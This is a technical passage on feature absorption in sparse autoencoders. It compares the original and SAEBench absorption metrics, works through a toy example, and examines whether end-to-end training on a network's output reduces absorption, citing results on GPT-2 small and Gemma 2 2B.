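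A better argument for the parent-plus-child decomposition is independent additivity, the other property that Ayonrinde and colleagues require. It means that each latent can be understood without knowing what the others are doing. "Starts with S" and "is the word *short*" meet this requirement. The S latent of a merged dictionary doesn't, because its exceptions depend on the other latents. This is a good reason for people to prefer the parent-plus-child decomposition, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

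Training several SAEs and checking whether they agree doesn't help either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that separately trained SAEs will learn nearly the same dictionary under certain conditions. One condition is that, for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. A child latent in a parent-plus-child dictionary can't meet this condition, because any two inputs that activate it also activate the parent. Merged latents can meet it because they never fire together. The guarantee can therefore apply to a merged dictionary but not to a parent-plus-child one, so a dictionary that recurs in every training run may still be the merged one.

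### Taking latents apart

If child latents contain their parents, it should be possible to break them into parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used 49,152 latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and trained the meta-SAE to reconstruct each latent's direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents".

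Many of the parts made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

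The letter components are the most relevant here. "Starts with E" is a true parent of "Einstein", and a word latent that writes its first letter is just what absorption should produce. Chanin and colleagues hoped that extending meta-SAEs might lead to a solution. But there are several gaps between this result and a demonstration of absorption:

- Not every part is a parent. Rugby doesn't imply Ireland, and the latent for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities. These look like associations.
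- The meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what the latents write remains unexplained.
- Decoder directions can't show whether the parent latent stays silent when the child fires.
- The method finds parts that rebuild a direction efficiently. It doesn't test whether later layers respond to those parts separately, as the "short" study did for one letter.

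Leask and colleagues doubt that any one dictionary size yields a complete set of units that can't be broken down further, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. Their own tests support this. When they used single latents as classifiers on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. The "short" study also fits this view, since the useful unit was the letter for spelling but would be the word for continuing a sentence.

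One could go further and say that a merged S latent isn't wrong. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, so whatever set activates a latent is a concept, whether or not people have a name for it. By that definition, "S words except *short*" is as legitimate a concept as "S words".

I think this defends splitting better than it defends absorption. With splitting, people can use the parent for a coarse description or the children for a fine one. A merged dictionary works poorly for both, because its parent latent has gaps and its word latents have letters mixed in. Those gaps also don't match anything we know about the network. In the one case researchers have examined closely, the model relied on the S direction to spell a word on which the S latent doesn't fire.

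## How is absorption measured, and how far can the score be trusted?

The "short" study required several experiments for a single word. To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned those experiments into an automatic test for thousands of words. SAEBench, now the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, later changed how the test identifies absorption, and the two versions can give very different scores for the same dictionary.

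### The original metric

Both versions measure absorption of first-letter features because a word's first letter is never in doubt. The words are single tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. The researchers train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of these tokens and measure absorption on the other 20%.

Chanin and colleagues then used k-sparse probing, which limits a classifier to *k* latents, to decide which latents are supposed to represent each letter. They first trained a classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights to zero, and kept the *k* latents with the largest weights. They then trained an ordinary classifier on those *k* alone.

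The latent chosen at *k* = 1 is the letter's first main latent. If adding one more latent raises F1 by over 0.03, that latent also becomes a main latent. This rule keeps harmless splitting from being counted as absorption. Without it, the latent for capital "L" would seem to absorb cases from the latent for lower-case "l".

Next come the tokens on which every main latent is silent but the probe still identifies the letter. For each of these, Chanin and colleagues estimated how far the model's confidence in the correct letter would fall if they switched off each latent. They used integrated gradients, a quicker approximation to switching off the latents one by one. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect passes two checks:

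- its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. When a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, the estimate uses a random sample of 200 of them.

Chanin and colleagues set all three thresholds by looking at examples. They judged that values from 0.01 to 0.05 would work for splitting, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in effect. They expect the metric to underestimate absorption because it leaves out tokens where the main latent fires weakly and tokens where several latents share the parent's direction.

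### The SAEBench version

Switching off a latent is informative only while the model still uses the information at that token. In Gemma 2 2B, attention moves the information about the letter to other tokens at around layer 18, so the original metric doesn't work past layer 17.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. If a latent has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and $p$ is the probe's direction at length one, the latent contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total from all other latents that contribute a positive amount. If $M$ is smaller than the activation's own projection onto $p$, the token's score is

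$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. The absorption score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

This version includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. Karvonen and colleagues added both after inspecting examples by hand, because these two kinds made up most cases in some SAEs.

The method can also set a minimum cosine with the probe, a minimum share of the letter's direction and a maximum number of absorbing latents. The settings in the SAEBench paper switch off all three, so when the main latents are inactive, a token gets the full score of 1 if any other active latent points even slightly along the probe.

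Some papers also report a stricter SAEBench score, the full absorption rate. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes it as counting a token only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies most of the letter's direction. *A Geometric View*, by Zhang and colleagues, used a similar rule with a minimum cosine of 0.025 and a minimum share of 40%.

Lower absorption scores are better, but SAEBench's charts show one minus the score, so higher is better on the charts. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes higher absorption scores as better, which is true only of the charted values.

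### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a dictionary has one main latent for S, and we test it on four words. The probe classifies all four correctly, and each activation has a projection of 10 onto the S direction.

| Word | S latent contributes | Other latents contribute | Largest ablation effects | Original metric | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 9 | 0 | Not tested | 0 | 0 |
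| snake | 6 | 3 | Not tested | 0 | 0.33 |
| short | 0 | 9, from one latent | 6.0 and 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| stone | 0 | 9, from three equal latents | 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The original metric skips "sun" and "snake" because the S latent fires on both. It counts "short", where one latent has by far the largest effect, but not "stone", where the top latent leads by only 0.1. SAEBench gives "stone" the full score and "snake" a third. The stricter rule with a 40% minimum share would count only "short", since each latent on "stone" supplies 30%. So the same dictionary scores 0.25 or 0.58, depending on the version of the metric.

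### Baseline results

Chanin and colleagues ran the original metric on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, across layers 0 to 17. Every SAE they tested had some absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs had more. The rate varied widely from letter to letter but showed no obvious pattern by layer.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends with their own metric. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. For every type, scores got worse as dictionaries grew, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

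Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in 36 of the SAEBench SAEs, all from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents absorbed 22–32% of tokens when L0 was between 20 and 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more absorbed more than 2.4%.

### What a low score can hide

An SAE with a high L0 can show almost no absorption and still have latents that detect their letters poorly. In the widest TopK SAEs at an L0 of 640, absorption was close to zero, but the average F1 of the first main latent for a letter was only 0.19. That latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, and only 16% of the tokens it fired on started with the right letter. Chanin and colleagues had already found a milder form of this trade-off in Gemma Scope, where letter latents in dense SAEs caught more of the right words but also fired on more of the wrong ones.

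An SAE can also score low because it hardly has a parent latent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, standard ReLU SAEs never scored above 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens. No other latent carried the letter on the tokens they missed, so those tokens didn't count as absorbed.

Across the 36 SAEs, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the share of tokens that the main latents missed and another latent took over, but at only 0.15 with the share of all missed tokens. So the score measures absorption, but it is a weak indicator of whether a parent latent is complete. To judge that, we also need the latent's recall (the share of the letter's tokens on which it fires) and its precision (the share of its firings that are correct).

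The same study also shows that real absorbing latents often overlap with the parent concept without lying inside it, so the proof's strict parent–child relation is an idealisation. In one TopK SAE, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. On average, about half the tokens that activated an absorbing latent didn't start with the parent's letter.

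### Does the score work on other concepts?

Nearly all the evidence on absorption comes from spelling. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) applied both kinds of test to other token properties. For last letters, absorption rose as L0 fell, much as it does for first letters. For capitalization, the two tests gave conflicting results.

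For capitalization, the projection test found absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the capitalization direction. The same test gave 53% for spelling. The ablation test found no absorption on any of 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

Dvořák checked some ordinary explanations. The 9B model did the task with 91% accuracy. The ablation test also worked at that layer, since it gave a rate of 4.5% for spelling. Even with prompts that lowered spelling accuracy to about 90%, the rate stayed between 1.7% and 3.5%. One possible explanation is that the SAE spreads capitalization over several latents, so one sometimes dominates the projection without the model depending on it.

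This result is fragile. It comes from a single post by one researcher, and the 95% intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly. The other properties in the test had too few tokens to be informative, and all the SAEs came from Gemma Scope. Dvořák also counted a token only when one substitute latent dominated the others by a factor of three, which the main SAEBench formula doesn't require. The post is a good reason to run an ablation alongside the projection test on any new concept, but it doesn't show that SAEBench scores for spelling are too high.

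The ablation test also has a weakness, because a dictionary can score better on it when the model spells badly. On first letters, the test's absorption rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection result stayed near 60%.

Other researchers have extended the measurements to concepts with more meaning than letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds families of related concepts to the letter task. The *HiPACE* study compared noun families from WordNet with artificial families, whose children came from unrelated parents. The real families showed a pattern that the artificial ones didn't, which is a useful control that the letter metrics lack. But *HiPACE* compares decoder directions, so it can't show whether a parent latent fails to activate on some of its cases.

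### A search without labels

All these tests need a list of words with known answers, which we don't have for most concepts. Another project tried to find absorption without such a list. In a merged dictionary, the S latent and the "short" latent never fire on the same token, but both write the S direction, so switching off either one should affect some of the same latents in an SAE at a later layer.

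The researchers looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They used about a million prompts to find pairs of latents that never fired together, then compared the effects of switching each latent off. If the method worked, absorbed pairs should have formed a separate group in which the two latents had similar effects. No such group appeared, and plausible cases of absorption turned up among both the most similar and the least similar pairs.

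Some of the pairs seemed unrelated, and others did fire together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-word latents were also a problem, because latents for "Barack" and "Obama", for example, would never fire on the same token and could have similar effects, although neither is a parent of the other.

The method also depends on the later SAE having a separate S latent. If the later SAE merges the features in the same way, switching off the first "short" latent affects only the second one, and the shared effect disappears. Similar effects on later computation therefore aren't enough to identify absorption, even when the latents never fire together.

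### What changes for an end-to-end SAE

Researchers designed both metrics for dictionaries trained to reproduce the whole activation. An end-to-end SAE only has to preserve the network's output, so it may leave out directions that matter little for ordinary text, possibly including those that encode a word's first letter.

Suppose we retrain the dictionary from the worked example, and the new "short" latent contributes 0.1 to the S direction instead of 9. The S latent still does not fire on "short", but the stricter SAEBench rule no longer counts the word as absorbed, because 0.1 is only 1% of the activation's projection.

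The original metric no longer counts it either. The metric adds the reconstruction error back into the network, so the S direction still reaches the model through the error, and switching off the "short" latent has little effect. Absorption seems to have gone, but the parent latent still misses every case it missed before. The main SAEBench score for the word is still 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.

The main score can also overstate absorption. An end-to-end SAE might have an S latent that fires on every S word but writes in a direction only loosely related to the probe direction. If that latent contributes 1 along the probe direction and small overlaps from unrelated latents add up to another 1, the score is 0.5, even though the S latent fired as it should.

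To show that training on the output restores the parent, a study would have to report recall, meaning how often the main latents fire on words the probe classifies correctly. It should also report how much of the letter's direction survives in the reconstruction. A lower absorption score is much stronger evidence of restoration if recall has risen and the reconstruction still contains that direction.

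### What changes for a transcoder

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so we have to choose which of the two to train the probe on. A probe on the input can be used to test whether the S latent fires whenever the first letter is S, but not what the latent writes, because its decoder directions are in the output space. A probe on the output can be used to test that, but only if the MLP layer writes the first letter. It may not need to, since the residual stream already carries that information past the layer. If it doesn't, a transcoder without an S latent might be describing the layer correctly.

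The closest comparison for a transcoder is an SAE trained on the same MLP layer's output. The SAEBench test works on such SAEs, as Gupte and colleagues showed in Gemma 2 2B. *DifFRACT* (2026) has a good design for the comparison, although it studies an image generator and measures reconstruction error rather than absorption. Its SAEs and transcoders had the same architecture, training setup and output space, so only the objective differed.

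SAEs and transcoders still have different tasks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder does not receive its target. A letter may be easier to read from the MLP layer's output than from its input, or the reverse. That alone could cause a difference in absorption, so a study should train one probe on the input and another on the output, and report both accuracies.

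### What a fair comparison must match

Absorption depends on so many other choices that a lower score for a downstream-aware dictionary means little unless the study holds them fixed.

- *L0.* A modest difference in L0 can outweigh any effect of the objective. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each method at several values between 20 and 200, because a single pair of dictionaries can't separate a better method from a denser one.
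- *Width and sparsity rule.* Wider dictionaries usually absorb more, and ReLU and TopK SAEs behave differently at the same L0. A TopK transcoder needs a TopK SAE of the same size as its baseline.
- *Training data.* Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. *AdaptiveK*, by contrast, compares its SAE with SAEBench baselines trained on 2,000 times as much data. Dvořák found rates in Gemma Scope about a third of those for SAEBench dictionaries of the same type, and attributes the gap to better training.
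- *Layer, probe and score.* The probe has to work well before a missed token means anything. The subspace-aware study averages only over letters whose probes reach an F1 above 0.6. Both dictionaries also need the same version of the score, with the same thresholds.
- *Random seeds.* Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different dictionaries, so each method needs several runs.

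We don't have a good estimate of how much the absorption score varies between runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited most of the other SAEBench metrics but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality. The results for the other metrics are a reason for caution about absorption scores too. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. On several measures, the best-scoring SAE was different for each seed.

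Absorption scores also appear to be noisy. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports error bars of ±13 to ±24 percentage points on its scores for Gemma 2 2B. With uncertainty that large, a gap of a few points between two dictionaries isn't evidence that one objective leads to less absorption than another.

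## Does training on the network's output keep parent and child separate?

End-to-end training replaces squared error with a loss that measures how much the network's predictions change. When the absorption results first appeared, one of the researchers suggested checking whether SAEs trained this way absorb less. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) later made that comparison on Gemma 2 2B and found that the end-to-end SAEs absorbed more. The mathematics also gives little reason to expect less absorption, except where the child feature doesn't affect the network's output.

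### Three training losses

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with three losses. Each SAE had a ReLU encoder and unit-length decoder columns, and each loss included an L1 penalty with weight $\phi$. The baseline, which they call local training, adds this penalty to the usual squared reconstruction error.

For the end-to-end loss, the network processes each text twice. The first pass runs normally and gives the probabilities $y$ for the next token. In the second pass, the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ replaces the activation at one layer, and the remaining layers turn it into a new set of probabilities $\hat{y}$. Training then reduces the difference between the two:

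$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i |f_i|$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. The network's weights stay frozen. The target is the network's own predictions, including its mistakes, so training does not reward the SAE for making the network better at predicting text.

This loss doesn't require $\hat{a}$ to resemble $a$. The later layers could reach the same prediction by a different route, perhaps through a response that the network rarely uses. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues added a third version that also compares the activations at every later layer:

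$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $\beta$ sets the weight of the extra term, and "ds" stands for downstream. Even this version has no term for the error at layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can still leave out anything the rest of the network doesn't use.

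### Why the output doesn't break the tie

In the absorption proof, the parent-plus-child and merged dictionaries produce exactly the same vector $\hat{a}$ on every input. The network computes its later activations and output from $\hat{a}$, so the downstream and KL terms are equal for both dictionaries.

The outcome therefore depends only on the sparsity penalty. The table uses the toy model from the proof, in which the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The decoder columns have length one.

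| Decomposition | Average squared error | Output error if later layers use both features | Output error if they use only the parent | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-plus-child | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Merged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.271 |
| Parent-only | 0.05 | Above 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The merged dictionary does better than the parent-plus-child dictionary under all three losses, and the L1 difference is the same for each. This holds whether or not later layers read the parent and child separately. Even in case A, where separate latents describe the network best, the end-to-end loss does not reward that better description.

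A common way of evaluating SAEs has the same blind spot. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) uses a normalised score based on the KL divergence:

$$1 - \frac{D_{KL}(P_{\text{SAE}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}})}{D_{KL}(P_{\text{ablated}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}})}$$

The denominator is the damage from setting the activation to zero, so a score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the output unchanged. Both dictionaries in the toy model would score 1, although only one has a complete parent latent. *C$^{2}$R* reports absorption separately.

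The tie shows which dictionary has the lower loss, but training may not reach that dictionary. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that theoretical results on dictionary learning locate failures in specified models without proving that every trained dictionary will have them. Changing the loss also changes the gradients, and therefore the path training takes. Any advantage for separate latents would have to come from that path, because the end-to-end loss still favours merging.

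### When reconstruction is imperfect

Real SAEs always leave some error, and here the two kinds of training can disagree. Squared error gives every direction the same weight. For small errors, the KL divergence also grows with the square of the error, but it weights each direction by how strongly the output responds to it:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e, \qquad e = a - \hat{a}$$

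The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation. Its entries depend on the input, so a change along the same direction can affect the output strongly in one text and hardly at all in another.

This affects partial absorption. When a child sometimes appears without its parent, a merged latent writes some of the parent where there is none. Under squared error, absorption stops where this extra error outweighs the saving in sparsity. Suppose that the output loss multiplies the cost of errors along the parent's direction by $w$. The earlier calculation then gives an absorption level of

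$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, w\, p_{01}}$$

with a maximum of 1. As before, $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, $p_{11}$ is how often the two features occur together, and $p_{01}$ is how often the child occurs alone.

Absorption that settles at 0.4 under squared error would fall to 0.1 when $w = 4$ and rise to 1 when $w = 0.25$. Training on the output should therefore reduce absorption when the output is unusually sensitive to the parent and increase it when the parent has little effect.

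For first-letter features, end-to-end training could reduce absorption or make it worse, depending on the text. A prompt that asks for spelling makes the output very sensitive to the S direction, as in the "short" study. In ordinary web text, the first letter of a word that the network has already processed seldom affects the next prediction. End-to-end training on such text would therefore give the S direction a low weight and could make absorption worse. A training set full of spelling questions might have the opposite effect. The formula ignores changes to the encoder, so it is better at predicting whether absorption rises or falls than by how much.

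### When the dictionary has to leave something out

The output loss can make a bigger difference when the dictionary is too small to represent every feature. Squared error favours features that account for a lot of the variation in the activation, whereas an output loss favours those that affect predictions, because dropping the others doesn't increase the loss.

In case B, later layers read only the parent, so dropping the child's latent adds no output error and frees that latent to represent something else. The parent latent then fires whenever the parent is present. This removes the absorption, but the dictionary no longer represents the child.

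The same loss would also remove hedging in case B. Under squared error, a dictionary with only one latent for both features learns mostly the parent's direction plus some of the child's. Under the output loss, including the child's direction doesn't reduce the error, and it raises the L1 penalty. A column of length one that points partly toward the child contains less of the parent, so the latent must fire more strongly to write the same amount of the parent. The total loss is therefore lowest when the column points straight along the parent.

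With columns of length one, an L1 penalty favors the parent-only dictionary in case B even when latents are plentiful, because its average L1 is 0.250, against 0.271 for the merged dictionary. If the penalty counts active latents instead, both dictionaries average 0.25, and only a shortage of latents would favor one over the other.

Training on the network's output probably doesn't help with words. A language model's prediction after "short" depends on that word, so the child's latent is worth keeping. The parent's latent, which represents the first letter, is at risk because if the output doesn't depend on the first letter in most training text, the dictionary with the lowest loss has latents for words and none for letters. The training is more likely to help with distinctions that make little difference to later computation. For example, if later layers treat letters and digits in base64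 strings alike, one base64 latent could replace several. That would reduce splitting without separating a parent from its child.

### The GPT-2 results

Braun and colleagues tested their losses in 2024 on GPT-2 small, mainly on the residual stream just before layer 6. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They measured how well an SAE preserved the network's behaviour by inserting it and recording the increase in cross-entropy, the network's loss when it predicts the next token. GPT-2 small's cross-entropy on their test text was 3.139. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

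| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Live latents | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Local, heavier sparsity penalty | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, lighter sparsity penalty | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end with downstream terms | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For roughly the same damage to the network's predictions, the local SAE needed 69.4 active latents on average, while the two end-to-end SAEs needed 27.5 and 36.8. At layers 2 and 10, the local SAE needed more than twice as many as either. Making the local dictionary larger or training it for twice as long didn't noticeably narrow the gap. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local one.

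Braun and colleagues tested whether part of this gain came from less feature splitting. Split latents usually point in similar directions, so for each latent they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder column and the nearest other column. On average, this similarity was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the version with downstream terms. Both differences were far larger than their statistical uncertainty.

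This suggests that output training reduces splitting, but the evidence is indirect. The end-to-end SAE had fewer live latents than the local one at similar cross-entropy (22,000 versus 26,000) but more at similar L0 (25,000 versus 21,000). Only the version with downstream terms had fewer than the local SAE in both comparisons.

Within each type of SAE, those with fewer live latents tended to have more similar neighbours, so the similarity measure doesn't simply rise with the number of latents either. Braun and colleagues suggested that it might depend more on L0 or on how well the SAE preserves the output, and called for further analysis.

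None of these numbers measures absorption. We'd expect a lower L0 if an SAE leaves out features that don't affect the output, but merging a parent into its children also lowers L0. A lower L0 therefore doesn't show whether the parent keeps its own latent.

Similarity between nearest neighbours isn't a good substitute for an absorption score. It would work in the toy model, where full absorption raises the cosine similarity between the parent and child latents from 0 to 0.71, but the effect is much smaller in real cases. In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, compared with about 0.6 for the S latent. If the two latents had nothing else in common, their similarity to each other would be about 0.07, so the nearest neighbour of the "short" latent is more likely to be a latent for a related word. Absorption could therefore disappear entirely and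 leave the average similarity between nearest neighbours almost unchanged.

Braun and colleagues also tested how easy the latents were to explain. One language model wrote an explanation from five of a latent's strongest examples, and another used it to predict the latent's activations on a sample of 20 strong examples. At similar cross-entropy, latents trained with downstream terms scored better than local ones at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10. At similar L0, the two kinds scored about the same. Absorption could hardly affect these scores, because the test used text where the latent fired strongly, and absorption shows up on text where it should have fired but didn't.

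### Different runs, different latents

The pure end-to-end SAEs also learned quite different decoder directions when Braun and colleagues retrained them from different random starting points. Local SAEs and those with downstream terms were much more consistent.

Comparing only decoder directions might exaggerate this problem. Many directions have almost no effect on the output, so two latents could fire on the same tokens and still write different vectors. But a later comparison of which tokens activated each latent in the dictionaries also showed much less overlap between runs for the end-to-end SAEs.

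With a pure end-to-end SAE, the error in the activations at each later layer was much larger than with a local SAE, although the final predictions were about equally good. So the network was reaching similar outputs through different intermediate activations. Adding the downstream terms brought the error in later layers close to that of the local SAE.

The KL term alone therefore doesn't fully determine how an SAE represents a parent and child. It scores separate and merged latents equally, and a pure end-to-end SAE may also write directions that the original network doesn't use for either feature. Adding the downstream terms limits those directions, but separate and merged latents still score equally.

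### A direct comparison of absorption

Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, compared training methods on that benchmark. The main experiment used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with *k* set to 20, 40, 80 or 160. There were three training recipes:

- squared error only
- a combination of KL divergence and squared error for all 500 million tokens
- squared error for 475 million tokens, followed by the combined loss for the last 25 million.

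Unlike Braun and colleagues' two end-to-end losses, Karvonen's combined loss keeps the squared error at the SAE's own layer:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Training recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch so that both terms have the same size. Otherwise one term could dominate, since their ratio ranged from about 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. The squared error, which makes up half of the loss, also limits how much the SAE can leave out, because it includes directions that don't affect the output.

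The SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout training did notably worse on absorption, even though their cross-entropy was comparable. They also did worse on three other SAEBench tests. RAVEL checks whether changing selected latents can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering related facts, such as its language. The other two tests switch off latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers.

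This is the most relevant experiment on end-to-end training and absorption, and it was well controlled in several ways. The SAEs had the same width and number of active latents, and trained on the same text in the same order. A difference in L0 can't explain the result, although it could for the GPT-2 SAEs matched on cross-entropy.

The result comes from one study of one language model. Without recall figures for the letter latents, we also can't tell whether word latents fired in their place, or whether the letter latents fired correctly but had decoder directions that don't match the probe.

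### Could the training setup explain the result?

Karvonen suggested that the order of the training data might be the cause. In ordinary SAE training, researchers can collect activations in advance and shuffle them, so each batch mixes tokens from many documents. The KL term requires running the network on whole passages, so the tokens in a batch come from the same few texts. In the main experiment, each batch was a single passage of 1,024 tokens. An SAE that updates on one passage at a time might learn the vocabulary of that passage instead of more general features.

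The unshuffled data doesn't fully account for the difference, because the SAEs trained on squared error alone used the same data. It would have to harm SAEs trained on the combined loss more than those trained on squared error alone. That could have happened, but the experiment provides no evidence that it did.

Karvonen also fine-tuned SAEs with 32 passages per batch instead of 2, so that each batch mixed more passages, and their SAEBench scores changed only slightly. But these SAEs had already been trained on shuffled activations, and the test covered only 25 million tokens. Unshuffled data could do more harm at the start of training, when latents are still forming. A better test would train SAEs from scratch on the combined loss with several batch sizes.

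The learning rate might also matter. Karvonen used one rate for all three recipes and balanced the loss terms to avoid retuning it. This simplifies the comparison, but the best rate for squared error may not be the best for the combined loss. Braun and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each type of SAE.

### Could the benchmark be missing better latents?

Karvonen also suggested that the end-to-end SAEs might be more faithful to the network and might have scored lower on SAEBench for that reason. Latents score higher on benchmarks when they match concepts people recognise, so an accurate dictionary could score badly if the network's own representations are more entangled than those concepts.

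Under the absorption test, a dictionary should have a latent for "starts with S" that fires on every such word. But if the network rarely uses first letters on ordinary text, training a dictionary on the network's output does little to favor such a latent.

The RAVEL result makes this defence harder to accept, because that test changes latents and checks what the model then outputs. We might expect a dictionary that better captured how the network works to give finer control over its output, but the end-to-end SAEs gave less. But RAVEL relies on concepts that people chose in advance, so it doesn't rule out the defence. The "short" study also counts against the defence, at least for spelling, because the model used the S direction on a word where the S latent did not activate.

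Karvonen's proposal would be easier to assess if we compared predictions about interventions. We could use each dictionary to predict how the output changes when we remove the parent, the child or both, then make those edits to the original activations to check the predictions. The higher absorption score would reflect a fact about the network if merged latents predicted better, and a fault in the dictionary if separate latents did.

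### Short fine-tuning and low-rank changes

The third recipe, which used the combined loss only at the end, matched or beat full end-to-end training on cross-entropy at every setting except *k* = 20, and took about half as long. Karvonen found that brief fine-tuning closed 20–50% of the cross-entropy gap between the original network and the network with an SAE inserted.

Karvonen then fine-tuned existing SAEBench dictionaries for 15 million tokens and ran the benchmark again. The results varied by type:

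| SAE type | Main improvements | Main declines |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Using single latents to detect known concepts; RAVEL | Removing a misleading cue from a classifier |
| TopK | Removing a misleading cue from a classifier; weakening a chosen classifier | RAVEL; unlearning |

Karvonen doesn't highlight absorption among the changes for either type of SAE. A complete parent latent should detect its concept well, but the detection test doesn't distinguish parents from children, so the improvement in ReLU SAEs can't show that fine-tuning filled any gaps left by absorption.

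Other experiments in the same study suggest that most of the gain in cross-entropy is unrelated to absorption. In one, Karvonen left the SAE unchanged and added a small correction to its output, $\hat{a} + UV\hat{a}$, where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices. This gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE. Every latent still fired on the same tokens as before, so an S latent that had not fired on "short" still did not.

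Another experiment changed the SAE's weights, but only through a rank-2 adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix. At rank 2, all the decoder columns can move only along combinations of the same two directions. Even so, the adapter achieved more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

A change this simple couldn't undo absorption across the alphabet. That would require removing the S direction from the latents for S words, the T direction from those for T words, and so on, which takes many more than two directions. It would also require removing a different set of exceptions from each letter latent's encoder. The gain must come mainly from a simpler correction that many latents share. After Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE, adding another correction to its output brought little further benefit, which also suggests a common source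 of error.

An earlier method adapts the language model to the SAE by freezing the SAE, inserting it into the network, and training low-rank adapters on the network's own weights. On Gemma Scope SAEs, this closed 30–55% of the cross-entropy gap. If the adapters come only after the SAE, its latents again fire exactly as they did before training, and the later layers just get better at using an imperfect reconstruction. Adapters placed before the SAE can change which latents fire, but then the dictionary describes an altered network. Karvonen also points out that in SAEs other than TopK, these earlier adapters can lower the loss by making more latents active.

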